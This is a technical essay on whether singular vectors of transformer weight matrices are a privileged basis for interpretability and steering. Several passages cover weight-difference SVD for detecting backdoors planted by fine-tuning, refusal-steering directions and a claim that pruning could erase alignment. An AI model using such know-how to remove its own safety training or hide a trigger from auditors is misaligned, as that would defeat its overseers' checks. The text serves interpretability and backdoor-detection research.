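# Are singular directions of weight matrices a privileged basis for behavioural control?

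## Singular vectors of a weight matrix and the claim to be tested

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which ties one input direction to one output direction with a fixed strength. These directions are called singular vectors. Since about 2022, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations neural networks perform, have applied the SVD to the weights of language models. Several groups report that single pieces correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours. If this held in general, the SVD would supply ready-made directions for reading, editing, steering and monitoring a model. The singular vectors would then be a privileged basis, meaning a set of directions that the architecture, the training or the computed function singles out from all rotations of that set.

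### Reading, scaling and writing

A neural network handles information as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long. Most of what it learns in training sits in its weight matrices. A weight matrix W takes a vector x and returns another vector, Wx, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the entries of x. One matrix in a small language model can hold twenty million numbers, and staring at them one by one rarely helps. The SVD reorganises the same numbers. It factorises W as UΣVᵀ, which amounts to the sum

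W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The vᵢ, or right singular vectors, are input directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. The uᵢ, or left singular vectors, are output directions with the same properties. The σᵢ are the singular values, positive numbers in descending order, and the whole list of them is the spectrum. The number of pieces, r, is the rank of the matrix. Multiplying by an input x gives

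Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ

So each piece reads how much of x lies along vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, call the three parts trigger, strength and write.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps (1, 1) to (3, 3), which has the same direction and three times the length, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Scaled to length one, these two directions are the singular vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and their singular values are 3 and 1. The larger piece has 1.5 in all four entries, the smaller has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the two pieces add up to the original matrix. An input of (1, 0) lies equally along both directions, so the larger piece contributes (1.5, 1.5), the smaller contributes (0.5, −0.5), and the output is (2, 1). The input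 and output directions are the same for this matrix, but in a network they usually differ and may not even have the same number of entries.

One can also build the SVD by search, as the blog post *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* does. The first vector, v₁, is the unit vector that W stretches the most, and σ₁ is the factor by which W stretches it. Each later vector is the one W stretches the most among the unit vectors at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the search ends when no such vectors are left. So far, "top" means only "most stretched".

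Singular vectors are not uniquely determined. Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the piece unchanged, so a singular vector has no natural positive direction. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions within their shared plane is equally valid. Exact ties are rare in trained matrices, but near-ties make the vectors sensitive to tiny errors. The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, which returns the singular vectors of a model's matrices, warns that numerical instability can give different results on different devices.

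### The best low-rank copy

By the Eckart–Young theorem, the first k pieces of the sum add up to the closest matrix of rank k to the original. This holds whether one measures distance by the largest stretch of the error matrix (the spectral norm) or by the root of its summed squared entries (the Frobenius norm).

Truncation is optimal in the spectral norm because any matrix B of rank k maps some unit vector w in the span of the first k + 1 right singular vectors to zero, since that span has k + 1 dimensions. On w, the error W − B acts exactly as W does, and W stretches every unit vector in that span by a factor of at least σₖ₊₁. The error of B is therefore at least σₖ₊₁, which is exactly the error of truncation. In the two-by-two example, keeping only the larger piece changes each entry by 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1, the square of the dropped singular value, while the squared entries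 of the original matrix add up to 10.

This result is about the matrix alone. The proof treats all input directions alike and doesn't involve text, tasks or meaning. If every input to the example matrix lay along (1, −1), the truncated copy would always return zero, and the piece that looked minor would produce all of the matrix's output.

### Where the matrices sit in a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), looks up a vector for each, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a description of this process that much later work on weights has adopted. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which is its starting vector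 plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by adding the product of another.

One of the two kinds of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Its input matrix reads from the stream into neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function, and an output matrix writes the result back to the stream.

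Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and the weights of a head combine into two products. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends. For a token with stream vector r and another with stream vector s, the score rᵀW_QᵀW_Ks sets how strongly the first attends to the second. The OV matrix, W_OW_V, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Both matrices are as wide as the stream, but their rank is low, often 64 or 128, because the head's internal space is narrow, so each matrix has at most that many singular directions to examine. Since the QK matrix produces a single score, both singular vectors in a pair read from the stream, instead of one reading and the other writing. The vector uᵢ reads from the attending token, and vᵢ reads from the token it attends to.

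The SVD is one of infinitely many ways to split such a product into rank-one pieces. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, split the same matrices by pairing each column of one factor with the matching row of the other, and these pieces also sum exactly to the original matrix. The SVD adds the constraint that the left singular vectors are orthogonal to each other, as are the right singular vectors. Whether this orthogonality plays any role in a trained network's computation is an empirical question.

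### Features, steering and further training

Researchers look for directions because they think models store concepts as directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) defines a feature as a vector that keeps the same meaning wherever it occurs and plays some functional part in the model. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activations (the vectors that pass through the network on a given input) are sums of such features. A model may have more features than dimensions, which is called superposition, and then the features cannot all be orthogonal. This is a problem for the SVD because it returns only orthogonal directions, and no more of them than the rank of the matrix.

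Steering means changing a model's behaviour at run time by modifying its activations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the common method, which replaces an activation x with x + αd, where d is the steering direction and α its strength. A popular choice of d is the average activation on prompts that show the target concept minus the average on prompts that lack it. One can also ablate a direction by subtracting the activation's component along it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, use addition and ablation as complementary tests. Adding a direction shows whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it gives evidence on whether it is necessary.

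Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model produce its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as the correct result of a mathematics problem. LoRA can carry out either kind of training with fewer computing resources. It freezes W and learns a low-rank matrix to add to it, so the change to W has only a few singular directions.

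### Weights, weight differences and activations

The phrase "SVD of a model" can refer to three different matrices, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

The weight matrix W itself is the simplest case. A top singular vector of W is a direction that the layer amplifies strongly, whatever in training caused it to do so.

The weight difference, ΔW, is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the model before fine-tuning. For an activation a, the product ΔW·a is the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix's output on that input. The top singular vectors of ΔW are therefore the directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix most. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these vectors to detect behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. They also tried the same method on W alone, which would remove the need for the original model. It detected the planted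 behaviour perfectly in some models but did little better than chance in others, so evidence about W and evidence about ΔW should be assessed separately.

SVD can also be applied to activations instead of weights. One runs the model on a set of prompts, stacks the resulting vectors as rows, and factorises the matrix. If the average is subtracted first, this is principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Many papers that describe steering with SVD factorise activations. Wang and colleagues, for instance, took 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, stacked the differences in activation at the last token, and used the top right singular vectors as steering directions. In the two models they tested, one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but five did not reliably control refusal in general contexts.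 Because the directions came from the prompts, such results are not evidence for or against the singular vectors of the weights being special.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) factorises the differences between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of its base model. These are closer to the weight difference, ΔW, and easier to mistake for it. But an activation difference at a given layer includes the effects of changes in every earlier layer and depends on the prompts chosen, whereas ΔW is the change in a single matrix and can be computed without running any prompts. The claim here concerns only W and ΔW.

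### Three claims that need separate evidence

Enthusiasm for singular vectors usually bundles together three claims.

One claim is that singular vectors match features, so that vᵢ or uᵢ points along something the model represents. Franco and colleagues defend a version of this for the QK matrices of attention heads. Xue and Andrzejak argue the corresponding claim for MLP layers in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026). They treat each right singular vector as a detector of some input pattern and the paired left singular vector as an "effector" that carries the meaning of the output.

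Another is that the top singular vectors matter most. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), on image networks, argues that because training penalises large weights, a feature needs a large scaling factor to persist through the layers. But *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the spectra of trained transformers with those of random matrices and finds signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

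Manvi and Tajreen's measurements on the open model Gemma-2-2B show how ambiguous "matter" can be. They measured how much of a layer's output on Wikipedia text lies along the left singular vectors of its output matrix. At layer 12, each top direction of the MLP output matrix carried on average 1.5 percentage points more of the output's squared length than a random direction did. Directions from separate SVDs of vertical slices of the matrix averaged 12.2 points more, and they conclude that a single global SVD summarises the matrix poorly. The averages exaggerate the gap. Orthogonal directions have to share the total, so 36 of them (the number that the default settings imply) cannot average more than about 2.8 points, whereas directions from different slices can nearly coincide and count the same output repeatedly. At 1.5 points each, 36 directions out of 2,304 carry roughly half of the layer's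 output by squared length, but this leaves open whether that half contributes to the model's predictions.

The strongest claim is that intervening on singular directions gives selective control, changing one behaviour without affecting the rest. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, report that in a pronoun task some directions consistently push the prediction towards "he" or "she", and that rescaling such a direction reliably changes the answer. They selected directions by training a mask to keep as few as possible while preserving the model's output on the task, rather than by the size of their singular values.

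None of these claims implies the others. A singular vector could match a feature that rarely affects the model's answers. One with a large singular value could contribute the same output on every prompt. Rescaling a direction that overlaps with many features will change the target behaviour along with others, so a test of control has to measure the effect on other behaviours too.

### Why it would be convenient

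The main alternatives to singular vectors need data. A probe, a simple classifier that looks for a concept in activations, needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, needs a great many activations and an expensive training run. Both can miss concepts that are absent from their data. Zhong and Raghunathan raise this problem for backdoors, hidden triggers that switch off a model's safety training. They note that developers often release a model's weights without its training data, and that an auditor who has never seen the trigger has nothing to train a detector on. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which the F1 score of sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when examples of the concept fell from half the data to one per cent. Some of that drop comes from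 how F1 is calculated, since false alarms lower it more when true cases are rare, but rare behaviours are still a real problem for these methods.

Computing the SVD of a weight matrix takes one call to a standard numerical routine and needs no prompts, labels or training. For ΔW, one also needs the original model, which can usually be downloaded if the models are openly released. Franco and colleagues note that if singular vectors do match features, a head's singular vectors form a short list of candidate features, and one pass of the model over a prompt shows which of them are present.

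The method's convenience depends on the orthogonal directions being the right ones to examine. Zhong and Raghunathan, who advocate the method, acknowledge this assumption in *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a short summary of their work. They also call the method coarse-grained and say it cannot handle superposition.

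## What would make singular vectors a privileged basis

The term "privileged basis" comes from Elhage and colleagues (2021), who call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. By their account, the only vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis are tokens, attention patterns (how strongly each token attends to every other) and MLP neuron activations. The residual stream does not have one, and neither do the queries, keys and values inside an attention head. Most of the singular vectors that researchers try to interpret are directions in the residual stream, so they are not privileged under the original definition.

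Later work uses "privileged" more broadly. Directions can be privileged because training favours them, even if the architecture treats them like any others. They can be privileged by the function the network computes, if they stay the same under every rewriting of the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. They can also be privileged by their causal effect, if disturbing them changes behaviour in a way that disturbing comparable directions does not. A set of directions can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

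### Neurons and outlier coordinates

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings as an example of a space in which the architecture privileges no basis. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹ leaves the model's outputs unchanged but completely changes the axes of the embedding space, so there is no reason to examine the original axes in particular.

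With an activation function in between, the rotation and its inverse no longer cancel out. ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes therefore differ from all other directions in that space. Features still need not lie along these axes. For Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis only makes it sensible to ask whether they do.

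Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested neuron axes in image networks. They trained a small network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Then they randomly rotated the first layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer, retrained the rest, and repeated this for each following layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The axes therefore matter, but networks that start from different random weights don't settle on the same ones. Even after the best possible reordering, the neurons of two trained networks correlated less than those of two untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks.

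A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) supports neuron axes, rather than singular vectors, as a privileged basis. It shows that two networks must share their neuron axes, up to order and scale, if the task is hard enough to need every neuron and the networks' activations already match up to an affine map at two adjacent layers. The proof for ReLU relies on the kink at zero, which an affine map can move but not remove. Ordinary wide networks have more neurons than they need, which may be why Brown and colleagues found no such agreement. In both cases, the nonlinearity privileges the neuron axes, which the SVD does not take into account.

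Training can create a privileged basis where the architecture has none. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They measured kurtosis, the heaviness of a distribution's tails. If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation should look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

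They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the kurtosis of their residual streams stayed near 3, so a transformer doesn't need the special coordinates. After ruling out layer normalisation and rounding, they suspected Adam, the usual optimiser, because it scales each weight's update separately. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, using a model with 12 million parameters. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed around 0 with plain gradient descent plus momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

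No comparable experiment shows that training favours the singular vectors of weight matrices. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version of the optimiser Muon as working in a frame given by the gradient's singular vectors, but those vectors belong to a single update and differ from the singular vectors of the finished matrix. Muon also gives all of them equal weight.

### Directions that survive a rewriting of the weights

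Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a direction that changes when we switch from one such set to another is not a property of the function.

One such rewriting applies a rotation R to the whole residual stream, replacing every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ and every matrix W that writes to it with RW. The rotations cancel, so the outputs stay the same. Since WRᵀ = UΣ(RV)ᵀ, the singular values don't change, and each reading direction v becomes Rv. Each activation x also becomes Rx, and (Rv)·(Rx) = v·x, so every component of the SVD responds exactly as before. The feature directions rotate too, so their alignment with the singular vectors doesn't change.

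*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) formally derives this freedom to rotate the residual stream. The rotation must be the same at every layer. It must also leave the vector of all ones in place, because standard layer normalisation subtracts the average entry. Many recent models instead use RMSNorm, which only divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation preserves that number, while a stretch along one direction does not. The SVD depends on this restriction to rotations, because right angles in the stream, and therefore singular vectors, would mean nothing if every invertible change were allowed.

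The rotation matters when comparing models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m that differed in their random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the autoencoder's explained variance came within 0.025 of its value on the copy it was trained on. Comparing the singular vectors of separately trained models entry by entry is therefore meaningful only after such an alignment. Rotation also affects which comparisons are meaningful within one network. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the cosine between one layer's top write direction and the next layer's top read direction stays the same under any rotation of the space they share. In a plain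 stack of layers with no residual stream, the cosine between the two layers' read directions can change under such a rotation, because those directions lie in separate spaces.

Singular values and vectors also depend on where the normalisation gains are stored. After dividing by the root mean square, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains can stay in the normalisation layer or be folded into the matrix that follows, and the model computes the same thing. If the gains are 1 and 3, folding them into the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) multiplies its columns by 1 and 3, giving rows (2, 3) and (1, 6). The singular values change from 3 and 1 to about 6.95 and 1.29, and the top right singular vector turns from 45° to about 74.5°.

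The folded matrix is better to factorise because it acts directly on the directions of the normalised stream. The rotation above also requires folding, since unequal gains and rotations don't commute. Elhage and colleagues recommend folding everything except the division. Two analyses of the same model that differ on this step will produce different singular vectors.

The matrices inside an attention head can be changed far more freely without affecting what the head computes. The attention score depends only on the product W_QᵀW_K, so it stays the same if one multiplies W_K by any invertible matrix M and W_Q by the transpose of M⁻¹, as *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) sets out. A suitable M can give W_Q any set of orthogonal reading directions within the subspace it reads from. It can even make the rows of W_Q orthonormal, so that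 all its singular values equal 1 and its singular vectors are arbitrary, while W_K compensates for the change. One therefore has to multiply the two matrices before taking the SVD. The same is true of the value and output matrices, because only their product is identifiable from the head's output, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows.

Ignoring this causes practical problems. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that KeyDiff can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. LoRA's low-rank update is a product of two factors, with the same freedom between them. *W2T* (2026), which makes predictions from LoRA weights, removes this freedom with an SVD of the product, and dropping that step hurt performance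 by far the most of all the changes tried.

Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. For two tokens at distance Δ, the QK matrix is W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K, where R(Δ) is a set of rotations in separate planes. RoPE limits the changes to W_Q and W_K that preserve attention scores to a rotation and a rescaling within each plane, but these can still change the singular vectors of W_Q alone. A head also has one QK matrix for every distance, each with its own SVD, and the usual product W_QᵀW_K is the matrix for distance zero.

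The matrices in an MLP layer can't be multiplied together, because there is a nonlinearity between them. With ReLU, however, one can multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number without changing the network's outputs. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the equivalent for the gated MLPs of Llama-style models, which have an extra input matrix that acts linearly. If the example matrix is an MLP's output matrix, dividing the second neuron's input weights by 3 and tripling its output column again gives rows (2, 3) and (1, 6), which turns the top writing direction from 45° to about 60.5°.

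However, training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, favours those of these versions in which a ReLU neuron's input and output weights have equal length, because that minimises the sum of their squares. The singular vectors of a trained MLP matrix could therefore still be meaningful as a result of training, but only experiments can show whether they are. Using the weight difference ΔW does not avoid the problem, because rewriting the original and fine-tuned models in the same way also changes the singular vectors of ΔW.

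### Singular values that nearly tie

Even for an agreed matrix, the singular vectors may be close to arbitrary. The diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1.00 has the two coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns them by about 32°. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, the same addition turns them by only 0.6°. For a symmetric matrix with diagonal entries a and b and off-diagonal entries e, the angle of rotation θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2e/(a − b), so it depends on the size of e relative to the gap a − b.

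The Davis–Kahan theorem generalises this to symmetric matrices of any size, and Wedin's theorem extends it to the singular vectors of arbitrary matrices. Roughly, the sine of the angle is at most the spectral norm of the disturbance divided by the gap to the other singular values. Both theorems also cover groups of vectors. If two singular values are nearly equal but far from the rest, the individual vectors are unstable but the plane they span is stable, so one can still make claims about the plane.

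A reader raised this problem in the comments on Millidge and Black's 2022 blog post, which interpreted singular vectors as lists of words. The post's plot of one OV matrix seemed to show nearly equal singular values up to the matrix's rank. Such a matrix is approximately a projection, so only the span of its singular vectors is meaningful. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because the drop at rank 64 dominated its logarithmic scale. A new plot showed that the values decayed roughly exponentially and that none was very close to its neighbours.

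This answers only the worst version of the objection. Suppose 64 singular values fall exponentially by a factor of ten in total, so that each is about 3.6% smaller than the one before. Rounding errors are too small to matter at that spacing, but the absolute gaps between the smallest values are a tenth of those between the largest. A modest change to the matrix, such as further training, could thoroughly mix the vectors with the smallest singular values while barely moving those with the largest.

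### More features than directions

When a network stores features in superposition, it has more features than dimensions, so an SVD has too few directions to give each feature its own. This happens even in a toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them in directions that were not all perpendicular, which caused some interference.

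Suppose all five end up as the corners of a regular pentagon. The matrix with those five vectors as its columns has two equal singular values, both √2.5, so its left singular vectors can be any two perpendicular directions in the plane. The SVD therefore misses three of the features and gives no information about where the other two are.

Singular vectors can differ from features even without superposition. Suppose a matrix reads two features 60° apart, with equal strength, and writes them to two perpendicular outputs. Its right singular vectors are the direction halfway between the features and the direction perpendicular to that. The top one matches neither feature exactly, with a cosine of 0.87 to each. Millidge and Black accepted the general point when another commenter made it. They suggested that the SVD might still find a reasonable share of the directions, and that where a model represents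 related features close together, a singular vector could be a useful average of them. That is plausible, but an average is poorly suited to changing one feature without affecting its neighbours. A theorem on whitened features gives conditions under which singular vectors do match features, and overcomplete decompositions avoid the SVD's limit on the number of directions.

### Privilege by causal effect

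A direction might fail all of these tests and still be useful for controlling behaviour. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes one such direction, the one that the model's final matrix assigns to the token the model is about to predict. Guda then removed that direction and ranked the remaining ones by how much activations varied along them across prompts.

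Guda, in *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, scrambled the leading group with a fixed random rotation at every generation step. The output first differed from the original after 1.17 tokens on average, and 42.3% of answers became a different kind of response. Scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace changed the text only after about 23 tokens, and changed the kind of response in 1.5% of cases. Some of this difference may be due to the size of the disturbance, because 12 random dimensions out of thousands contain little of the activations' variation, so scrambling them disturbs the model less.

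*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) controlled for the size of the change by comparing tilts of the same angle. Oskin took the vectors that attention heads copy between tokens in five 12-layer models and tilted them 10° towards the directions that the final matrix reads. This raised the loss 64 times as much as random tilts did. When each token kept its own tilted vector instead of mixing it with the others, the ratio fell to 1.05, so the damage came from the mixing. With mixing, the ratio fell from 64 at 10° to 16 at 40°, because a rotation that large is harmful in any direction.

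The same work suggests that the task leaves much of the internal basis arbitrary, although the output vocabulary gives some directions a causal role. Oskin inserted 13 different fixed rotations into the residual stream over 25 training runs, and the models reached the same quality each time. A singular vector is privileged only if removing or rescaling it changes a behaviour in a way that doing the same to a comparable direction does not.

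### Rotation controls and chance levels

How much such a test can show depends on which directions the singular vectors are compared with. A rotation control keeps a matrix's singular values and randomises its singular vectors. The loosest form replaces both U and V with random orthogonal matrices. Almost any trained matrix should outperform this control, because its directions have some relation to the data. A stricter form rotates only the top k singular vectors among themselves, which preserves the subspace they span. If the rotated vectors look just as interpretable, or steer just as well, then the subspace is what matters and the singular vectors are one arbitrary basis for it. Whoever labels the vectors should not know which set they come from.

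Claims that a singular vector matches a feature usually rest on the cosine between the two, and the cosine expected by chance depends on the dimension. In d dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along any fixed direction is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the average absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)). (The absolute value matters because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.) This average is 0.029 in 768 dimensions and 0.017 in 2,304, so a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance for a pair chosen in advance.

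Oskin warns that these numbers are easy to misread when expressed as angles. In models with 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions, a random direction averages more than 89° from any single axis. Guda finds it striking that the prediction direction lies 84° to 87° from the main axes of variation. If those angles are to single axes, the prediction direction is closer to them than a random direction would be on average.

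A cosine found by searching for the best match must be even higher to be meaningful. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the token vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for an arbitrary vector would have a cosine of about 0.16, more than five times the average for a single pair.

All of these figures assume that directions are spread evenly, but they are not, because Adam produces outlier coordinates. If two vectors in 1,280 dimensions have unrelated entries of size 1, except for one coordinate where both have the value 20, their cosine is about 0.24. That is more than ten times the chance level, regardless of what the vectors represent. A fair baseline has to draw its random directions from the model's own activations or weights, so that they share the same outliers.

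## Whether a large singular value marks an important direction

A singular value σᵢ measures only how much the matrix scales input along the direction vᵢ. The size of that direction's contribution to the output, σᵢ|vᵢ·x|, also depends on how much of the input x lies along vᵢ. A direction with a large singular value can therefore contribute less than one with a small singular value if inputs usually have a much smaller component along it.

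Suppose the inputs to the earlier matrix, with singular values 3 and 1, rarely lie along its first right singular vector. One input in a hundred has a component of 1 along that vector, half have a component of 1 along the second, and all other components are zero. Because the output directions are orthogonal, the average squared length of the output is the sum of σᵢ² times the average of (vᵢ·x)². The first direction contributes 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and the second contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second direction therefore supplies 85% of the average squared length, although its singular value is a third as large, and the best rank-one approximation of the matrix discards it.

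Truncating the SVD is guaranteed to minimise the average error on data only when inputs use all directions equally. Real activations do not, since a few outlier coordinates in the residual stream are much larger than the rest. An input component of 20 with a gain of 0.2 contributes 4, as much as a component of 2 with a gain of 2. This weakens the argument, made for image networks, that a feature needs a large singular value to persist through the layers, because a feature with large activations can persist with a small one.

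How often a direction is active doesn't determine its importance. A direction active on one prompt in a million could carry a backdoor trigger, while one active on every prompt could have no effect because no later layer uses its output. Deleting directions and measuring how the model's outputs change is a more direct test.

### The spectrum of an untrained matrix

A matrix of pure noise also has large and small singular values, so a trained spectrum needs a baseline. Random matrix theory supplies one. If an m × n matrix (with m no larger than n) has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, then for large matrices its singular values ν follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, with density

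P(ν) = (n/m) · √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πs²nν)

between the limits ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m), and zero outside them.

The range of singular values depends strongly on the shape of the matrix. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, and the values are densest near it. For a 768 by 3,072 MLP matrix with s = 0.02, the values run from about 0.55 to 1.66, so the top direction has three times the gain of the bottom one before any training.

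Staats, Thamm and Rosenow use the law as a null hypothesis in *Small Singular Values Matter*, treating agreement with it as a sign of randomness and departures from it as signs of learning. This inference is reasonable, but departures can have other causes. The law assumes that all entries have the same variance, so a random matrix whose columns differ in scale also departs from it. The outlier coordinates that Adam produces could have that effect.

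A matrix can agree with the law and still matter to the network, as one of their experiments shows. They trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 images and, in one of them, froze the first two layers at their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53.5% accuracy and the other 46%. Then they deleted singular values from the first two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The ordinary network still scored 50%, while the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing, because its later layers had learned to depend on the exact output of the random ones.

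### Learning at both ends of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues examined the language models BERT (an early model that fills in missing words), Pythia (410 million parameters), and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In all three, the query matrices had many singular values above the upper limit, while those of the attention-output matrices stayed close to the law. The query result is better evidence about training than about function, because one can rewrite W_Q and W_K together without changing any attention score.

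More surprisingly, MLP matrices in BERT and Pythia had singular values below the lower limit as well as above the upper one. In Llama, the two MLP matrices that read from the residual stream also had these small outliers, but the matrix that writes back to it had none. Staats and colleagues suggest that the shape of a matrix explains where small values can carry information. A square matrix starts with many values near zero, so a small one is not unusual. In a non-square matrix, all the values start well above zero, so one falls below the limit only if training pushes it there.

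They then checked whether the outlying singular vectors were related to the data. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix of the input activations, whose eigenvectors are the principal axes along which activations vary. The overlap of a right singular vector is its highest cosine with any of these axes. For the MLP input matrix in BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the vectors with the largest and smallest singular values, far above the roughly 0.12 expected for a random direction's best match among 768 axes. It dropped considerably for the vectors in between. In Pythia, the top singular vectors had already begun to align with the activations after 1,000 training steps, while the smallest ones gained their overlap late in training.

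However, the measure counts a match with any axis, including one along which activations barely vary. A high overlap therefore shows that a singular vector follows the structure of the data, but not how heavily the model uses that vector. The pattern also varies by layer. In Pythia's block 15, the singular vectors with small singular values in the MLP output matrix had no such overlap.

Deletion experiments test more directly whether a model uses these directions. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity on books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly for every type of matrix. For query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the deleted singular values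 got smaller, although individual heads can still compute attention through small singular values. For both MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting groups from the middle.

The directions with the largest singular values mattered most in this test, but among the rest, the size of a singular value was a poor guide to the direction's importance. This would happen if activations were strong along some directions with small singular values.

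Staats and colleagues also tested BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs when they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they deleted them afterwards. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that when the singular values are split by size into ten equal groups, the smallest group can be the third most influential after fine-tuning.

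They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning, and warn that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment. A simpler explanation for the BERT result is that fine-tuning after the deletion gives the model a chance to repair the damage, whereas fine-tuning before it does not. The Pythia result also counts against their reading, because the small singular values in that model's MLPs mattered without any fine-tuning. The warning about alignment is an extrapolation, as neither experiment measured safety behaviour.

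### When deleting the tail improved answers

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced a single weight matrix of a trained model with its truncated SVD and found that the model often answered questions better. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), involves no further training, only a search over which matrix to truncate and what share of its rank to keep. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the standard search covered 56 MLP matrices and seven shares, or 392 candidates. They picked the best candidate for each task on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

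For GPT-J, the best choice was always an MLP input matrix, but the rank and layer varied by task, with layers in the table ranging from 0 to 27.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Layer | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 27 | 1% |
| Questions about Wikidata entries | 51.8% | 65.9% | 27 | 1% |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 27 | 10% |
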